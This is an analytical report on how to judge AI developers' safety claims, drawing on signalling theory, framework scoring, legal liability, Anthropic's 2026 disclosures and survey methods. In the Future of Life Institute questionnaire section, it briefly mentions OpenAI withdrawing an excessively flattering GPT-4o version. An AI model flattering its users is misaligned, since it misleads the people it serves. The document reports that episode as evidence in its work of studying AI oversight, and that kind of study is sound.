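Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. It can still carry information, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in their 1982 article *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator considers every level equally likely and wants to grant an amount of freedom equal to the true level, but the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer whose model is at 0.6 would claim 0.7, so the regulator can't take such claims at face value.

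A rougher message can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3), and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Every developer below 0.3 does better by admitting it, and every developer above does better by saying "high". In general, if b is the extra freedom the developer wants, it can credibly send n different messages only if

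2n(n − 1)b < 1

When b, the gap between the developer's interests and the regulator's, is 0.1, the developer can credibly send at most two distinct messages. When b is 0.02, the limit is five. Once b reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from anything the developer says. A company whose interests differ from its audience's may therefore find that only vague statements are believable, so vagueness alone doesn't prove bad faith. The model assumes that the regulator can neither check a claim nor punish a false one. If the regulator can do either, more precise claims become possible.

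Michael Spence's 1973 article *Job Market Signaling* described how people can be believed even when they have a motive to exaggerate. Employers can't see ability directly, but if able people find schooling easier, a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful. The signal works because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality.

Suppose being trusted on safety is worth $50 million to a developer, and it can invite auditors to publish whatever they find. A careful developer expects this to cost $10 million, while a careless one expects it to cost $80 million, mostly from losing customers after the findings appear. Only the careful developer will invite the auditors. If trust becomes worth $100 million, both will, and outsiders can no longer use the invitation to tell them apart. A $30 million donation to a university would not help outsiders tell them apart at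 either value, because it costs both developers the same.

In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's technology policy institute CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which distinguishes them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

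| Mechanism | When the company pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of its systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, over time, if it follows through | Investment in models that people can interpret |

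Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands, but a company that has built a testing facility has already spent the money, whether or not it backs down later. The facility is informative only if a careless company would have been less likely to build it. Installment costs can also be less binding than they look. A company that announces five years of outside verification can stop paying after one, and Quek notes that such a signal may need to be backed by a further promise with a penalty attached.

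Quek also ran experiments about international relations to test how credible people found each kind of signal. All four kinds raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The experiments measured whether people believed the signals, which may differ from whether they should have, and the signals came from states rather than companies.

In a case study on large language models, *Decoding Intentions* contrasts OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a rush among competitors, with Anthropic, which held back its own chatbot, Claude, until the following year. Imbrie and colleagues treat the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its stated concern about racing more credible. Toner, a coauthor, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor. But Anthropic could also have waited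 because Claude was unfinished or because it had too few computers to serve customers, and in either case it would have given up much less revenue by waiting.

### How far a statement should move an observer

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports the view that a company gives safety high priority:

likelihood ratio = P(statement if priority is high) / P(statement if priority is not high)

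Suppose 99 percent of companies that give safety high priority declare that safety matters to them, and so do 97 percent of the others. A company that gives safety high priority is then about 1.02 times as likely (0.99 / 0.97) to make the declaration as one that does not. If an observer initially thought there was a 40 percent chance that a company gave safety high priority (odds of 2 to 3), the declaration multiplies those odds by 1.02, raising the chance to about 40.5 percent. Even a sincere declaration is very weak evidence, because nearly every company would make it anyway.

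Now suppose 30 percent of high-priority companies, and 6 percent of the others, promise to let outside evaluators publish without company edits. The ratio is 5, so if a company makes this promise, the same observer should raise the estimated chance that it is high-priority from 40 to about 77 percent. Not making the promise is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.70 / 0.94, and lowers the chance only to about 33 percent.

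Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the share of companies that make a statement limits what they can be. If 11 of 12 companies make it, and 40 percent of companies give safety high priority, then at least 86 percent of the other companies must make it too. The ratio therefore can't exceed about 1.16, even if every high-priority company makes the statement. Each statement has its own ratio, and multiplying the ratios is safe only if the statements are independent evidence.

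### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, coded frameworks on a much larger scale in a study that first appeared in December 2025. They scored twelve companies that had published frameworks after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same pledge but published nothing. The study's 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification (how a company finds out what could go wrong), risk analysis (how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk), risk treatment (its safeguards), and governance (who decides and who checks).

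Each company received between 0 and 100 percent on every criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The weighted averages were low:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
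| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

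Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a benchmark that they expected no company to meet, drawn from industries with decades more experience. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore does not mean that it is 34 percent safe or that it does a third of what it should.

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best-scoring practice on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that stronger promises are feasible. That seems right for governance, where the composite reaches 75 percent, because board risk committees are already an established practice. But the 54 percent is probably somewhat too high, because scoring involved judgment and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects scores that happened to be generous. One researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed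 the scores, which catches mistakes but doesn't show how closely independent coders would have agreed.

Many of the lost points came from discretionary wording. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most consequential steps, including pausing development, and usually left the final decision to executives. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and some thresholds became less precise over time. Google DeepMind had set one at AI research "substantially accelerating" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as its example, but Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the commitment could lapse if a competitor released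 an equally dangerous model.

The scores also help estimate likelihood ratios. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to release a model. If 40 percent of the twelve give safety high priority, those companies are at most about 1.4 times as likely as the others to have such a description. All twelve scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so a company that made that promise would stand out.

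Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not reflect practice. A company with good internal controls may write little down, and another may publish detailed promises and ignore them. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. Under the study's scoring, a company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high to be useful. And a promise can require nothing of a company because its condition will never arise. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may have less reason to expect to have to keep such promises. G42's third place also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write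 its framework.

Frameworks are only a small part of what companies publish. De and colleagues studied 75 safety-related documents from three chatbot companies using critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that examines how language supports power and authority. They found that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. The companies described risk as broad and urgent, and presented their own committees, monitoring and gradual releases as the response. De and colleagues argue that this makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

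The finding about accountability matters for the "actor" code because a sentence that makes safety everyone's job doesn't give any particular actor a duty that an outsider could check. The broader argument is harder to test because the method assumes from the start that language exerts power, and a company that sincerely wanted help from users and governments might write much the same sentences.

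### What the law adds to the cost of a statement

Either a company or a legislature can make a promise more costly to break by attaching a penalty. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear. A promise that a company "may" do something would be especially hard to violate.

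The fine is small for the largest companies. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million was about eight minutes of revenue. A violation could do the company much more harm through lost trust or repeated fines, but the fine alone barely constrains it.

The European Union has gone further in specifying what a framework must contain. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Under the Act, these developers face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, 3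 percent would be about $2 billion. However, the fines are for breaching the Act, and breaking a commitment in a framework will not always do that.

Older laws also apply. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to a purchase, and it has used this power on privacy promises for decades. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over personal data. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, including with true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over such statements in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive.

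Courts often dismiss general expressions of value as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A company therefore takes little legal risk by saying "We take safety seriously," whether or not it does. It takes more risk by saying "We tested this model for six weeks" if it tested the model for only two and the difference would matter to a buyer.

### What Anthropic told different audiences

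In the second half of 2026, Anthropic discussed in several channels how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speedup matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to notice and prepare for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic published a risk report in mid-August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a financial news item, reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not, in the company's view, twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the private version, calculated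 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it is hard to call false. But readers could easily have concluded that the company had ruled out a factor of two, when it had not. A coder who records a factual claim should therefore also record whether it came with a range, since a precise number can mislead as much as a vague phrase.

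In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the report's conclusion.

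Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a disclosure document called an S-1. On November 10 it stated in its amended S-1 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The statements concern somewhat different things, which may explain some of the apparent reversal. The August report covered the period up to July, and the threshold in the November filing could be met by an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. The facts may also have changed. Most METR staff on a parallel assessment thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised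 them. METR's review appeared five days before the filing, so one can't tell from the order of events whether Anthropic was responding to new evidence, METR's criticism or the prospect of lawsuits from investors.

News in the filing that frightens regulators may also please investors, so it would be too simple to treat the filing as an admission against Anthropic's interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as a plan to use AI to build better AI faster, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors would see the faster research as good news.

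Mowshowitz also argues that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if so, this is weak evidence of how committed the company is, because shareholders dislike costs, and careful and careless companies both have reason to reassure them. Warnings of disaster in a filing are weak evidence too, because listing a risk helps protect the company if investors later sue.

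Some of Anthropic's statements are harder to explain as salesmanship. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. A company that cared only about its image would have been less likely to volunteer this, though the gap itself is evidence of poor upkeep.

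Anthropic's dealings with METR are similarly mixed. Few careless companies would let an outside evaluator see so much, and METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. But METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially, so the redactions are weak evidence of either motive.

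### When liability makes companies vaguer

When companies are penalized for breaking promises, they can respond by promising less. Suppose a careful developer plans twenty releases next year and expects to miss any fixed testing deadline 5 percent of the time because of illness or equipment failure. If it promises a 30-day deadline for each release, it should expect one violation, but it should expect none if it promises only "timely" testing. Its lawyers will recommend "timely", and so will a careless rival's, so the wording will no longer help anyone tell the two companies apart.

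The same fear can keep useful information private. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage notes that companies worry sharing too much could hurt them commercially, reputationally and legally. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that this is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. That gives outsiders a reason to want such commitments, but it doesn't give companies a reason to make them.

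There is little evidence yet of how strong this effect is for AI. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their wording in August and September 2025, shortly before California's governor signed SB 53, so the law can't have punished them for the earlier wording. But the bill had been before the legislature since January, so they may have been preparing for it, and two companies are too few to judge the effect by.

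Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must cover, as the EU's Code does, so that a company can't escape liability by leaving a subject out. Brundage suggests requiring every company to share certain information, so that none is put at a disadvantage by disclosing alone, and using neutral auditors who can confirm a claim without publishing the evidence. Until such measures are common, an analyst who sees a company's promises become vaguer should check whether the company had recently faced a new legal risk, and whether companies that didn't face it changed their wording too.

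## Surveys and questionnaires on AI safety, and how they mislead

Companies can leave awkward facts out of a safety framework or a press release. An outsider with a questionnaire can ask every company the same questions, including those that rarely talk about safety. An anonymous survey can also reach employees who would never speak in public. But the answers depend on who replies, how the questions are worded and what respondents think will happen to their answers. Privacy researchers have run into all of these problems, and some of their most useful evidence comes from people who claimed not to care about privacy.

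### People who say little and do much

Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (2023), looked for people who play privacy down but protect it anyway, the opposite of the usual mismatch. They asked 60 Americans what they did to keep others from observing or learning about them, and turned the answers into a list of 77 behaviors, such as lowering one's voice during a sensitive conversation. Another 255 people each saw ten behaviors drawn at random from the list and reported how often they did each one and their main reason for doing it. On average, they had done 7.7 of the ten at least once.

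Three days later, the researchers invited this group back to rate 45 statements. Twenty-five were general, such as "My life is an open book", and the other 20 expressed a preference or worry that matched one of the ten behaviors. The final analysis covered 73 people, of whom 52 (71 percent) had protected their privacy in some way and had also given a dismissive answer that seemed to conflict with it.

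A participant could be counted as having a mismatch for as little as once shielding a phone screen and also calling their life an open book. The average participant was dismissive about only 4.3 of the 45 statements. When the researchers described 46 of the participants with a mismatch as perhaps not caring much about privacy, 32 rejected the description. If those 32 are no longer counted, the share of participants with a mismatch falls from 71 to 27 percent.

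Motives explain part of the remaining mismatch between stated worries and behavior. Participants named privacy as their main reason for a behavior only 30 percent of the time, even though the list of behaviors came from people describing how they protected their privacy. One participant kept a second email address just to stay organized. In the initial count, 45 percent of participants had done something protective while denying the matching worry, but that share drops to 21 percent when only behaviors done mainly for privacy are counted. Some participants also misunderstood the statements. One denied worrying about sensitive documents because they took the statement to mean digital files, and they worried only about paper ones.

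Either correction removes more than half of the apparent contradictions, but that share probably overstates how many came from the way people read the questions. People can easily reject an unflattering description of themselves even if it is accurate, and having another motive is different from misreading a statement. In a follow-up survey of 49 participants, people said they had been thinking of privacy differently in only 15 percent of general mismatches. In 43 percent, they said the protective behavior had reduced their concern.

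That last explanation also applies readily to organizations. A hospital that requires its own doctors to test software before it influences treatment may call this "quality assurance" and have no AI safety policy. Its staff may rarely mention the danger because they think they have dealt with it. An analyst who counted safety statements would rank the hospital below a start-up that had published a long safety manifesto but done no testing.

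Motive still matters for predicting what an organization will do next. If a developer logs everything its models do so that it can fix bugs, the logs are also useful for safety, but the developer may stop keeping them when storage becomes expensive. An analyst should therefore ask what the organization does and why, without relying on the word "safety" to find the relevant practices.

### How questions and respondents shape the answers

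Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In 2005, Carlos Jensen, Colin Potts and Christian Jensen compared what people said about online privacy with what they did in an experimental store. Shoppers seldom opened the privacy policies, and many overrated their knowledge of privacy technology. Some of those who overrated themselves were probably mistaken rather than boasting. In AI safety surveys and questionnaires, companies can earn a better public grade with flattering answers, and employees may exaggerate if they suspect a manager will see their replies.

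Small changes in wording can also greatly affect answers. In the study by Colnago and colleagues, 92 percent of participants rejected the idea that privacy was unimportant to them, but only 60 percent rejected "My life is an open book". Wording affects experts just as much. Fortune (2026) reports on a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 percent chance when asked specifically about such a disaster caused by humans losing control of AI. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

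Abstract wording can also hide what an organization would have to give up for safety. *New Survey*, a 2023 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. This is a reasonable way to find out which practices experts favor. But a respondent could agree with all 50, since agreeing with one never meant giving up another. An executive who agreed with them all would reveal nothing about how the company makes trade-offs.

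Some survey questions raise the concern they are supposed to measure. In 2011, Alex Braunstein, Laura Granka and Jessica Staddon gave three groups of 200 people a survey about sharing their files and messages. Each version had stronger privacy warnings than the last, and the warnings changed the answers significantly. Similarly, employees who have just read ten questions about AI disasters may rate their employer's caution differently from employees who began with questions about office life.

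A questionnaire can change a company's conduct, since a company that learns it will have to describe its emergency plan may write one before replying. Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He said the institute's own questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Such influence would be welcome, but the answers would then describe how companies behave when they expect to be questioned.

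Selective response can mislead because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Someone who cares intensely about privacy may refuse to take a privacy survey. Of the 255 people in the first part of Colnago and colleagues' main study, 111 came back for the second, and the researchers set aside 38 of them, mostly people they had used to test the questions. The remaining 73 had done 7.9 of their ten behaviors on average, almost the same as the full group, but nobody knows what the people who didn't return thought about privacy.

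Some companies also stop taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74 percent of the companies its researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit transparency reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a change in which companies the researchers contacted, because of the nine companies scored in both years, all nine prepared reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025.

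Another weakness of company questionnaires is that one person often answers for everyone. The behavior that Colnago and colleagues' participants most often linked to privacy was making sure they were alone before doing private things online, yet 29 percent gave a main reason other than privacy. One person's explanation would have been wrong for many of the others. In a company, the head of policy may know what the safety framework requires but have to ask an engineer whether anyone followed it last month.

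Averaging the answers of several people at each company makes a survey more reliable. Suppose that when one manager rates each company's safety practices, 30 percent of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between companies and the rest depends on who answered, a reliability of 0.3. Averaging the ratings of five managers from each company raises the reliability to (5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.68. The formula assumes that the managers' errors are unrelated, so it fails if all five repeat the same briefing from the communications team.

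### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire of this kind is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts grade developers on safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed 35 questions (34 according to the instructions) to nine companies on April 20. Companies could skip questions, and because they could share the link among colleagues, the published answers don't show who wrote them. The institute told companies that the graders would consider their answers. It acknowledged that it couldn't independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

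Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Four of the five respondents said they had commissioned independent outside tests of their latest model before release, and Z.ai said it had not. If all the answers are true, between four and eight of the nine companies (44 to 89 percent) commissioned such tests, depending on what the four that didn't reply had done.

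Tegmark told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that they care". Earlier editions don't fit this reading very well. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) received replies from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. Graders for the accompanying *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) still ranked Anthropic first of the seven, xAI fourth and Zhipu AI sixth. For the winter edition, five of eight companies replied, Fortune (2025) reported.

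A company may stay silent because it has something to hide, or because its lawyers are cautious, its staff are busy or it dislikes the people asking. Mistral, for instance, objected that the index penalizes developers that let others download and modify their models. A change in one company's behavior is a little more informative. xAI replied in 2025 but not in 2026, so it had once thought the exercise worthwhile. But SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and new managers may have decided not to reply.

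The results also depend on how the institute treats missing information. In rating whistleblowing policies, which protect employees who report wrongdoing, it gave zero points wherever it had no information. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing questions by choosing "No changes since last year". Google DeepMind, which has no public policy, scored 5.6 out of 10, apparently because it had described its internal policy in an earlier survey. Z.ai, which had chosen "Prefer not to answer" in the July 2025 answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), scored zero. The zero is a fair score for openness, but Z.ai's employees may have better protection than it suggests.

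Some of the most believable answers are unflattering. OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities when a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, and that outsiders finished their safety tests only after many internal teams were already using the model. A company that only wanted to impress the graders could have skipped both questions. The Future of Life Institute then advised OpenAI to assess such risks before broad internal use, so OpenAI's candor may have brought it criticism that silent companies avoided.

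Answers that make a company look good need more support. Z.ai ticked all five boxes on emergency response, including one for a live drill within the past year. Its answers may be true, but ticking boxes takes little effort, and Z.ai attached no documents. OpenAI answered the same question by describing how it withdrew an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025, an event outsiders can check.

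Counting only the yes answers about independent testing makes them look more reassuring than they are. The institute defined an independent organization as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes and named several testers, but in its next answer it listed only three as free of financial ties: the US and British government institutes and METR. METR had not directly evaluated this model because it lacked the capacity. Meta also answered yes, but the first tester it listed was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49 percent stake in 2025.

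The wording of some questions also caused problems. When the institute asked which forms of retaliation each whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibited, OpenAI objected to the wording. Its policy forbids retaliation in general, and the law already counts dismissal and demotion as retaliation. A company whose policy listed more forms could tick more boxes without necessarily protecting anyone better. The institute also asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping "the AGI you're trying to build" safe (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Answering no would sound reckless, and all four companies that answered said yes. Anthropic chose the option for an unpublished plan, but when asked why it hadn't published the plan, it linked to a published document.

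The published answers also contain clerical errors. The form listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models to describe, but OpenAI and Anthropic answered about newer ones. The answer in OpenAI's column on whether the company released the same version it tested is about Google DeepMind's Gemini, so a reader could attribute Google DeepMind's conduct to OpenAI.

### Asking the staff

Employees see things that a company's official answers leave out. In industries such as construction and manufacturing, researchers have long measured safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much their managers prioritize safety. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues pooled studies of workplace safety and found a correlation of about −.39 between accidents and a work group's average climate rating, but only about −.14 for individual employees' ratings. If climate and accidents each followed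 a bell curve, a group with an above-average climate rating would have about a 63 percent chance of having fewer accidents than average. Group averages probably track accidents more closely partly because one person's grudge or good mood affects them less.

Injuries can also affect survey answers, since employees who have just seen a colleague injured may think worse of their managers. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies by whether they measured safety climate or injuries first. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −.24, while injuries predicted later climate at about −.29. The first correlation doesn't prove that a better climate prevents injuries, because a factory with old machinery may have had many accidents both before and after the survey. Beus and colleagues also found that some climate surveys included questions too close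 to the injuries being predicted, which inflated the correlation. Still, the most robust predictor of injuries was how committed to safety employees thought their managers were.

These results may not carry over to AI developers. Factory workers often face the danger themselves and notice near misses, whereas an AI model may harm people its developers never meet. Severe AI accidents are also too rare to correlate with survey scores, so researchers would have to count smaller events, such as skipped reviews.

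The Future of Life Institute treats it as good practice for a company to run an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear. It mentions no such survey in its entries on the nine companies. A company could meet this standard with a poor response rate. If 60 percent of staff reply and 70 percent of those agree, the share of the whole workforce that agrees could be between 42 and 82 percent.

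Outsiders have begun to survey AI developers' staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. In June 2026 it was still recruiting and had published no results. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI promises not to rank companies, so employees gain nothing by defending or attacking their employer, but the results also won't show which company is more careful. The survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI also advertises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter the employees who are most afraid.

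Companies may resist calls to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned for this.

Other evidence comes from employees who volunteered their views. In July 2026, Fortune reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. This shows that concern extended beyond a few dissidents, but we can't infer from it what percentage of employees were concerned, since some may have agreed but been afraid to sign, or never seen the letter. TIME described an earlier report whose authors had privately heard worries from employees of several labs. Such accounts can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

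### The list experiment

A list experiment lets employees report something sensitive without any one of them admitting to it. To estimate how many employees have kept quiet about a safety concern for fear of losing their job, researchers could randomly divide the staff into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I traveled for work this month". The second group sees the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared for my job". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them, so an employee in the second group who answers "2" could mean any two of the five.

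If the second group's average is 2.15 and the first group's is 1.80, the difference implies that 35 percent of employees have kept quiet. This assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. An employee for whom all five statements are true would have to answer "5" and give themselves away, so the harmless statements should include one that is true of almost nobody.

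The price of this protection is precision. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error (at 95 percent confidence) is

1.96 × √(1²/100 + 1²/100) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points. The true share could easily be anywhere from 7 to 63 percent. A direct question to the same 200 people would have a margin of only about 7 points if everyone answered honestly. The list would typically be more accurate only if fear moved the answers to the direct question by about 14 points or more.

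Narrowing the list's margin of error to 10 points would take about 770 people in each group, so the method suits only large workforces. Choosing harmless statements that give similar totals for most people helps a little. If the standard deviation fell to 0.7, the margin with 100 people per group would be 19 points. Researchers could also combine responses from several small companies, but they would learn nothing about any one company.

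### Writing better questions

A good question is about a particular event that the respondent can remember and someone else can check. It also lets the respondent mention what the organization gave up for safety.

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Is safety a priority at your company? | What was the longest delay that a safety concern caused to a release in the past year, and which release was it? |
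| Do independent experts test your models? | Who tested your latest model, who paid them, and on which dates did they have access? |
| Do you have an emergency plan? | When did you last rehearse your emergency plan, and can you attach the report? |
| Do your managers care about safety? | In the past three months, did you see anyone skip or shorten a required safety check? |

Researchers should ask about ordinary practice before they mention danger. Where wording might affect the answers, they can give a random half of the staff the opposite version of a statement and report how far the answers differ. They should also send the factual questions separately to people in policy, engineering and security, and publish any disagreements. The form needs separate boxes for "no", "don't know" and "won't say", and anyone who scores either of the last two as zero should say so.

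It also helps to tell companies in advance that an auditor will check some of their answers. If a company gives false answers to four of 35 questions and the auditor requests the records behind five answers picked at random, the auditor has about a 48 percent chance of picking at least one false answer. Checking ten would raise the chance to about 76 percent.

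## Checking whether a specific promise was kept

An auditor who can see a company's records can check its claims directly. Other outsiders have to look for promises that would leave a public trace if kept, and decide what to conclude when they find no trace. They also have to make sure they compare each promise with the conduct it covers.

### Matching the statement to the act

The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed the compatibility principle, which requires an attitude and a behavior to match in action, target, context and time. Researchers should therefore compare a general attitude with a broad set of acts. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen asked students about their attitudes to religion and which of 100 religious acts they had performed. The attitudes correlated only weakly with most single acts, but above .6 with an index of all 100.

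Mismatched measures may also explain part of the privacy paradox. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus, a theory that people disclose information when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. The review checked whether each study measured costs and disclosure on the same dimension of privacy. For instance, a study has mismatched measures if it uses worry about data collection, an informational cost, to predict how openly people discuss their feelings, a psychological disclosure. Measures were mismatched in 66 percent of the studies that found no significant link between costs and disclosure, compared with 32 percent of the studies that found a link.

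Peng and colleagues also describe a 2023 analysis by Philipp Masur, in which the choice of privacy-concern questions accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in results. Questions that closely matched the behavior gave stronger and more consistent effects. Matching doesn't fully explain the results, since a third of the successful studies had mismatched measures too, and significance also depends on sample size.

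Suppose a developer states "We value safety" and then publishes the safety report on a new model three weeks after releasing it. The delay does not show that the statement was false, because the statement mentions no report or date. If the developer had promised "We will publish a safety report on every new model on the day we release it", an analyst would need only the release and publication dates to see that it missed its deadline. Judging whether the developer values safety would instead take a record of many acts over several years, including how long it tested each model and how it handled accidents. Checking a promise of computing power for safety research, such as the one OpenAI made in 2023, requires figures on the computing power provided.

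### Turning eight commitments into thirty questions

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

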